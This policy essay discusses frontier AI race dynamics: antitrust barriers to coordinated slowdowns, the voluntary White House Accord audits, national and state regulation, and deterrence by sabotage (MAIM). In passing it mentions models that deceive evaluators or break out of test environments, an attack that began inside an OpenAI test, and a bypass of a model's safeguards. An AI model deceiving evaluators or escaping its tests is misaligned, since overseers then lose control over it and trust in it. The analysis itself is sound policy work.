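Some of this disagreement is about different kinds of cooperation. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which had already been going on for several weeks. Amodei wanted a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but the second step of his plan also includes limits on progress. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The 2014 statement covers actions such as warning a rival about a newly discovered attack, but it doesn't clearly cover an agreement to delay the next model by six months.

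Companies that follow the usual legal advice can share safety findings, but they can't promise one another to slow down. Mondaq recommends that they define any collaboration narrowly, limit the exchange of commercially sensitive information and keep making their own decisions.

In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a joint slowdown by AI companies was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection from antitrust law. By then, plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits alleging that companies had coordinated the pace of AI development. It is safer for companies to lobby together for a rule that the government then imposes on all of them, which American law generally allows.

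### The White House Accord

The US government did not limit how fast companies could develop AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

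The companies promised four layers of controls and audits, quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. First, internal controls would monitor models during training and deployment for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and keep models from hacking into systems. Second, an internal team would check those controls and see that problems are fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess whether the controls work. Fourth, an independent board committee would oversee the whole system and receive the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

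The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no penalties, no federal agency in charge, no list of approved auditors and no detailed standards for what auditors must test. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor.

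On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to a deadline of 31 December for forming their internal teams and hiring outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Companies face some outside pressure. The FTC has opened an investigation of several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that publicly claimed to follow the Accord but didn't might face a charge of deception. Cooperating also carries legal risk. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the companies' regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, even though the companies made no promise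 about speed.

### What audits can achieve

Gan argues that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company still decides how much compute to use for capability research and gains as much as before by speeding up. Audits could still make companies put more effort into safety. Gan estimates this effect by raising the share of compute that all three companies in the model use for safety research.

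| Compute spent on safety | Compute spent on capability research in a race | Risk of catastrophe in a race | Risk under a common rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

With five times as much compute for safety, the risk falls by 21 percentage points. If the companies had kept capability research at 50% instead of responding by racing harder, the risk would be about 46% by Gan's formulas, so the faster race cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. If audits make safety research more productive instead of increasing its share, the companies' response cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain.

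Even so, a fall from 75% to 54% would be a large achievement for a voluntary agreement. But the Accord might not bring anything like a fivefold increase in safety research, since the companies promised only to monitor their models, check their controls and fix problems.

Gan's model also leaves out one way audits could affect the speed of development. OpenAI didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own tests. If an outside auditor could find similar failures at all six companies, and each had to fix them before continuing, audits would slow development whenever safety fell behind. For this to work, the standards due in January would have to specify which results require a company to stop. Otherwise, a company under pressure could accept the auditor's report, promise improvements and release the model anyway.

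Audits might also make a later agreement on pacing easier to keep, if they let companies learn quickly about one another's internal progress. Amodei writes that the Accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators, but the third layer requires only an assessment of whether a company's controls work, which an auditor could complete without following the company's research day to day. The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish the results, and the auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival trying to judge whether it was safe to slow down would learn very little from the audits.

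## How does the aim of national leadership shape regulation?

The White House Accord leaves six companies to regulate themselves, and President Trump has resisted anything stricter. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), he sees the industry as critical for global competition and the stock market. China and the European Union also want to lead in AI, but they define leadership differently and place different duties on developers.

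### What each government means by leadership

For the US government, leadership means staying ahead of rivals, above all China. In Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies needed freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 covers much more than models. CERRE points out that it treats energy, data centres, chips, software and technical standards as one national asset, and that it calls for other countries to adopt the American version.

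In 2017 China set targets to catch up in AI by 2020, put it at the centre of its economic transformation by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. Since 2025 the government has put more weight on spreading AI through factories, farms and services. CERRE suggests that American policymakers took the long-term targets literally, and that this may have helped draw China into a two-country race.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act sets the aim of leading the world in secure, trustworthy and ethical AI. The EU also wants to catch up in building AI, especially since Mario Draghi's 2024 report on its weak competitiveness. These aims can conflict, because rules meant to make AI trustworthy also take time and money from European companies that are already behind.

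The table shows what the law required of frontier developers in December 2026. "Operations" are the calculations a developer uses to train a model.

| | Main duties | Who has them | Can the authorities stop a model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal government | None specific to frontier models; review before release is voluntary | Developers that choose to take part | Only under other laws, such as export controls |
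| California | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model above 10²⁶ operations | No |
| European Union | Test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those above 10²⁵ operations | Yes |
| China | Security assessment and filing before some launches; content controls and labelling | Companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China | It can set conditions on public launch |

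### American federal policy since January 2025

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. Trump later described Biden's order as an attempt to "paralyze this industry".

The best evidence that competitiveness changed a particular rule comes from May 2026. The White House had drafted an order that would let the government examine powerful models before their release, but Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

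Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) mentions a more mundane possibility, that several chief executives couldn't attend the ceremony. That might explain the delay, but it wouldn't explain why the review period became shorter. The draft gave the government 90 days to review a model, and the order Trump signed on 2 June gave it 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

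Participation under the signed order is also voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order explicitly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the dangers.

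Ten days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that Anthropic couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again.

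The department gave no public reason, but Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company objected that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the letter in practice created an arbitrary licensing system, with no formal tests or agreed threshold for danger. Safety may not have been the only motive, since the government was also in a long dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. The episode is hard to describe as deregulation, but it is easier to understand if leadership means staying ahead of rivals, because the department relied on laws meant to keep useful technology from foreign militaries. A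 government with that aim may leave developers alone for months and then intervene abruptly when it thinks an adversary could benefit.

### The fight over state laws

With few federal rules in place, the states have written their own. Trump issued Executive Order 14365 to stop them, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and would stifle innovation in a race the country had to win.

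Only Congress or the courts can cancel a state law, so the executive order relies on pressure. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The order also called for a bill that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety or a state's own use of AI.

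One target was Colorado's law, which required developers of AI for decisions about jobs, loans and housing to manage the risk of discrimination. The law firm Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against the law. Colorado had already delayed the law after objections from industry and the federal government. In May 2026, the state replaced the duties to manage risks and assess impacts with a right for consumers to ask for a human review.

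California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act survived, but it is milder than SB 1047, the bill the state's legislature passed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a means of shutting a model down, testing protocols and outside audits. The governor vetoed it, which CERRE attributes to concern for the state's AI industry. The 2025 Act requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, but doesn't set a level of safety they must reach. A company can still weaken its framework if it discloses the change publicly.

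New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out close to SB 1047, but the state then rewrote it to match California's milder law. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has gone further by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam in *United States*.

Trump's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for frontier models than for ordinary uses of AI, because New York's frontier law closely resembles California's, and a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of the California law's requirements. For AI as a whole, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

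Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on how developers build models for a period of three years. It would have left alone most state laws on how people use models (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

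The two representatives moved the draft's safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July. That bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan announced a revision that sets what lawyers call a federal floor, which overrides weaker state laws but lets stricter ones stand. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

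### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026 the FRONTIER Act had two main competitors: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and let states keep stricter laws.

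The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. Independent organisations would check developers, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. The revised version would add audits and disclosure where AI systems help build their successors. The MONITOR Act would also use independent organisations, but developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, and would require models to meet government standards. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies. Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

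It is also the only one of the three that could directly limit speed. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources developers use to build new models. Limits applied to every American developer at once would be the kind of common rule that slows the race in Gan's model. The weakness is that, although the government could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, most other measures would start only after 18 months, which is as long as the whole takeoff lasts when Gan's three companies race.

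Some other bills would cover less than their sponsors' speeches suggest. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

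In September 2026 Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, writing that strong regulation would drive the industry "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they would need eleven Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

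Republicans who support these bills tend to present them as a way to win the competition with other countries. Erin Houchin, a cosponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said in a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that innovation and guardrails were both necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". Politicians use the aim of national leadership to argue both for and against regulation, so it doesn't settle whether to regulate.

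### China's binding duties and its guidance

China's binding rules depend mainly on whether a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that some services need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before launch. After launch, the company must control content, protect users and label what its AI generates. The main law for chatbots, the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services of 2023, also covers some of the work before launch, since regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind a public service.

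AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a national standards committee called TC260, covers dangers much closer to those that worry American developers, including models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is guidance, so ignoring it isn't in itself illegal, and it gives independent evaluators no legal right to watch a training run.

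A Chinese company could therefore train a dangerous model for internal use under few binding duties specific to frontier AI. Open-weight models are another gap in the rules. Zhao notes that releasing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a public service, and that the developer can't withdraw the copies once others have downloaded them. Chinese plans have favoured open-source AI since 2017 because it spreads the technology through the economy, so closing this gap would hinder industrial policy.

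According to CERRE, the Chinese government cracked down on the largest technology firms in the early 2020s, but then seems to have given private companies more freedom because it needed them to stimulate the economy. It kept its controls on public content, which also serve its interest in social stability.

### Stronger powers and later deadlines in the EU

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. For the first year the European Commission could not fine a developer that failed to do this.

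Since 2 August 2026, The Next Web reported that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined €1.2 billion. These powers also apply to American and Chinese developers that offer their models in Europe.

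In the same summer the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school, and AI in products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the first set of duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and the second from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

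The Commission had presented the Omnibus as a way to simplify its digital rules and help European companies compete. Competitiveness was probably not the only reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late. The amendment left the main duties on frontier developers in force, and it banned apps that use AI to undress people in photographs.

### Does competition drive rules down everywhere?

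A regulatory race to the bottom happens when governments weaken their rules because each fears losing business or power to a more lenient rival. Some of the evidence fits this description. Trump repealed Biden's order and cut the review window, the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, and the EU gave companies more time, all at least partly in the name of innovation or competitiveness. The titles of global summits have changed in a similar way, from "safety" at the first one in 2023 to "action" in 2025 and "impact" in 2026.

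Outside the US federal government, frontier developers have more binding duties than they had at the start of 2025, which suggests that competition has not driven rules down everywhere. California's law took effect in 2026, New York's and Illinois's will follow, and the European Commission can now fine companies and restrict their models. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the CCIA, a technology trade group, had asked for a veto. China has kept binding controls on AI services offered to the public through years of trying to catch up with the United States. These controls are weaker evidence on catastrophic risks because the Chinese rules closest to those risks are still guidance.

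One reason for this pattern is that companies can't relocate to escape rules that depend on where they sell. A developer that wants European or Chinese users has to follow European or Chinese rules wherever its offices are. A government that relaxes its own rules can still attract start-ups and data centres, but it can't free its companies from duties abroad. Voters may also punish a government that regulates too little.

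CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, despite federal opposition to state laws. This is counter-evidence, but the standard is fairly low. The leading companies already published such frameworks, so a law requiring them mainly prevents a company from stopping. States could agree on this requirement more easily than on shutdown mechanisms or outside audits.

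Competition seems to have delayed rules, weakened them or made them voluntary more often than it has prevented them. It is hard to say how much it contributed in any one case, since politicians may cite a rival because the argument is popular. The cut from 90 days to 30 is the most convincing example, because the president raised the objection while the text could still be changed. Colorado's retreat and the EU's postponement mostly affect AI used in everyday decisions, so they are weaker evidence about frontier models.

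### What rules cost

Claims about the cost of regulation often mix up different costs. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the association's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it doesn't measure what developers spend on compliance.

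When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is about 5–9% of the system's value. That could matter to a small company that sells recruitment software, but the estimate doesn't apply to frontier models, whose developers have different duties and spend far more on development.

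Delay probably costs a frontier developer much more than paperwork does. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 averages more than $4 billion a month. If a review held back its best model for a month, the company could still use the chips for other work, but it might lose customers to a rival that released first. A review that also applied to all its competitors would reduce that loss.

### Would regulation hand the lead to a rival?

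The best argument against strict rules is that they slow only the countries that adopt them. If American developers have to wait and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose its lead without making the world any safer. People who want regulation also take this argument seriously. In November 2026 Dario Amodei proposed a law to slow AI development but rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

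How much a rule shortens a lead depends on what it delays. If the lead is about 6.5 months, a 30-day review before release equals about 15% of it, and the 90-day review in Trump's draft would have equalled nearly half. A developer can keep working on its next model during the review, so each release comes one or three months later than it otherwise would, but the delay doesn't accumulate from one model to the next.

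Amodei's proposal could slow developers more. He suggests a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successors. If developers produced two such models a year and made no progress during the waits, they would lose four to six months a year. A rival that kept up its pace could then close a 6.5-month gap in one to two years.

That is close to a worst case, because researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait. Chinese developers would probably slow down too, since they rely partly on distilling American models and would have to wait longer for each new one. China would also still have much less compute. One short delay therefore seems unlikely to give China the lead, though a long series of them might.

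The main reply is that a country can also lose its lead through accidents and lost public trust. A rule that prevented the attack on Hugging Face might also have prevented the slowdown at OpenAI that followed. Anthropic unexpectedly had to switch off Fable after a letter from the Commerce Department, when by the company's account the model had already reached hundreds of millions of people. A review before release might have delayed the model, but it would have taken place before customers came to depend on it.

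Lost trust may already be limiting the American advantage in compute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. If such measures spread, they could slow the construction that the American lead depends on.

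It is less clear that safety rules would have changed those votes. Many people object to data centres because of electricity prices or water use, and auditing a frontier model does not address either. The argument from trust is stronger for a serious accident, after which a government with no rules in place might halt much more than it needed to.

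## Would a large lead for one country make the world safer?

Opponents of strict rules often treat a lead over China as a safeguard in itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for this view in "The Free World Must Prevail," an essay in his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give whoever builds it first complete military dominance. He also takes its dangers seriously, and thinks only a country with a comfortable lead would have time to deal with them.

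### Two years or two months

Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors very quickly. At some point developers may need to pause for perhaps six months to make sure they can still control their systems, or move much of their compute from capability research to safety. A country only two months ahead of its rival wouldn't dare to do this, but a country two years ahead could use up part of its lead to do so.

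A large lead would also let the winner set standards for everyone else. Aschenbrenner writes that once it is clear the United States will win, the country should offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs, and in return they would accept safety rules and limits on who may have the most dangerous systems. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology. He thinks a treaty between evenly matched rivals would be much less stable, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, either side could win by secretly breaking the treaty.

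American officials also want to win, but they say much less about using a lead to improve safety. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The Trump administration called winning the race "imperative" in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Against racing to AGI* quotes both documents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

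If the American lead is about 6.5 months, a six-month delay would use up nearly all of it. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore requires a much larger lead than the United States has, and trying to get one may leave less time for a safety delay. If American developers doubled their pace for a year while Chinese developers carried on as before, the lead would grow to 18.5 months of progress at the Chinese pace. But if Chinese developers doubled their pace too, they could cover the original gap in 3.25 months, which would halve the time available for a delay.

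### Racing and the ability to stop

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing damages the safety work it is supposed to make possible. They use a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, with a safety threshold much like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tests can warn a developer that it is about to pass the threshold, but the warning helps little unless someone can then stop. Carlsmith calls the ability to stop "capability restraint". A race weakens this ability because every stop lets the rival gain ground. As a result, much safety research loses its value.

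Developing AI faster also leaves less time for safety research, so, as in Gan's model, a faster developer knows less about safety at every level of capability.

The best reply is that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to help with the research. Amodei made a similar point when he said that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little. A country might therefore do better to race ahead now and use its lead to pause later, when each month of safety research would achieve more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that frontier models can help, but only with part of the problem. Faster AI progress doesn't build trust between governments or speed up the passage of good laws. Racing also makes a later pause politically harder, because it would follow years of leaders telling voters and investors that slowing down meant defeat.

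Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only it holds back. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because first place may not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is only narrowly true. With those numbers, a state that races gets 1 instead of 0 if its rival also races, and loses nothing if its rival holds back. The case for restraint therefore depends on the other benefits that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect from cooperation, such as joint safety research. If those benefits raised the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 4, a state should hold back whenever it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. They warn that their numbers are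 meant to show only an order of preference, so the 50% threshold is just an illustration.

They also doubt that China is racing to AGI. In 2025 they pointed out that governments were investing fairly little in frontier systems, researchers were still moving between countries, and many of the best models were open-weight. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still saw no public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that even the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government racing in secret might look much the same from outside. But if China isn't racing, an American rush to AGI could persuade it to start.

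### Why a rival might attack first

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race and argue that these make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and want to survive, then China would see an American project close to success as a threat to its existence. It would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly small nuclear weapons.

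They consider three ways the United States might avoid this and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its project, but it would have to conceal enormous electricity use, supply chains and the movements of its researchers. China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety. Espionage wouldn't solve the problem either, because the United States loses its lead if Chinese spies can steal its models, and China has more reason to attack if they can't.

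Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote that there would be a big incentive to disable an enemy's computing clusters before it was too late. This is awkward for his proposed deal, because a rival would have most to gain from an attack just when American victory became clear. China would also have to rely on a promise of non-interference that the United States could soon break without consequences.

The United States had a similar lead from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union refused and built its own bomb, helped by secrets its spies had stolen from the Manhattan Project. The two countries didn't sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, when both had large arsenals. This is evidence against the idea that a lead produces an agreement. However, neither country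 attacked the other to end or preserve the American monopoly.

Rendall and colleagues give other reasons to doubt that a rival would start a war. Officials with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that foreign governments may come to fear American dominance even while experts remain deeply uncertain whether it is technically possible. A war could therefore start even if that dominance was never achievable.

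### Power inside the winning country

Aschenbrenner mainly fears that a Chinese victory would lead to permanent dictatorship. A ruler with robotic police and soldiers that always obeyed would no longer have to worry about coups or popular revolts. Katzke and Futerman point out that the same technology would be just as useful to a would-be dictator in Washington. If superintelligence can defeat any foreign army, whoever controls it also has a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. The controller might be one company, a project's director or part of the national security establishment.

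Human soldiers can refuse illegal orders, which makes a coup harder. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would preserve this protection only if it put constitutional principles above its operators' instructions. A democracy should decide in public what those principles are and who may change them, but a race forces it to decide quickly and in secret, if it decides at all.

Aschenbrenner's answer is to rely on the American constitution, with its divided powers. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China, provided the United States stayed democratic, but they object that winning could destroy its democracy. This objection applies most strongly to a single national project. Several competing companies now hold the best American models, which gives the country some protection against any one of them. A new Manhattan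 Project would remove that protection.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a third approach in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They also expect states to attack a rival's bid for dominance, and want to turn this into a deterrent they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would watch the others' AI projects and threaten to disable any that came close to superintelligence.

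A state would begin with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a rival's training run, and could move on to open cyberattacks, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say sabotage would clearly be justified against an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no human involvement. They want rivals to discuss such limits in advance, allow some inspection and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that only a military strike could stop them. They hope this arrangement would hold for some years, until states could agree on something more stable.

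The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence depends on the victim's ability to retaliate. By Tan's formula, leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, an attacker with an even chance of destroying the other side's arsenal should strike only if it would gain more from success than it would lose in a nuclear war. If the chance of success is one in ten, the gain must be nine times the loss. In Tan's model, a country that loses the race to AGI can't retaliate afterwards, so any deterrent has to work before the winner finishes.

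Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be built underground easily, and because most developers have poor security. Their critics mostly doubt that states would know when to use sabotage.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states may struggle to detect a rival's progress towards superintelligence. A state can count a rival's chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more and be much harder to see. The American government was surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model developed with far less computing infrastructure than American rivals used. If the United States missed a breakthrough like that near superintelligence, it would act too late. It might also attack for no reason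 if it saw China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, because satellite images like those of Huawei's Horinger site can't show what the chips are computing.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least includes inspection and regular talks. This is a fair point, but a government that has promised to sabotage threatening projects, and prepared to do so, is more likely to act on a mistaken report.

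The risk of escalation grows as security improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to defend their most important AI projects much better in future, perhaps with the help of AI. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, rivals could attack those projects only with missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that cyberattacks have seldom done severe, well-targeted damage, even in wars between countries that are good at them.

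Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, in a critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state that stops its project loses it for certain, whereas sabotage might fail, so the threat can deter only through its side effects, mainly wasted money and the danger of a wider conflict. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival, which would have to divert resources to defence and would reveal its intentions by refusing to talk. Their answer implies that MAIM would do more to slow a race than to prevent one.

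Researchers also disagree about where to set the threshold for a response. *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that the scheme as proposed is unlikely to be effective or stable. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, one of his reasons is that an intelligence recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. They reply that most forecasts give months or years, and that a threat can work without a precise threshold. For example, no country has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response.

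That comparison is only partly convincing. A government knows whether it has shut down another country's power grid, but full automation of AI research may arrive gradually, so two governments could honestly disagree about whether a project had reached it.

### Evidence on the disputed premises

Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence that being first to superintelligence would be decisive. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years, about the same as the coalition's advantage, while a 6.5-month lead would be worth a little over five years. He thinks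 a lead of a few months could still be enough if early superintelligences could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking.

But unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner suggests that superintelligence could find hidden submarines and build near-perfect missile defences. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, expects countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Edward Geist argues that AI may make it easier to deceive an enemy about where weapons are, which would help nuclear deterrence survive. These are all arguments by analogy that nobody can test in advance.

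The evidence on how fast methods spread is better. Aschenbrenner observed in 2024 that a leading Chinese model had matched GPT-4 more than a year after its release. The more recent estimate of 6.5 months uses a different measure, but it does not suggest that the American lead is growing towards two years, even though the United States has about seven times as much compute. Distillation partly explains this, and theft could shrink the lead further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would keep out a determined great power.

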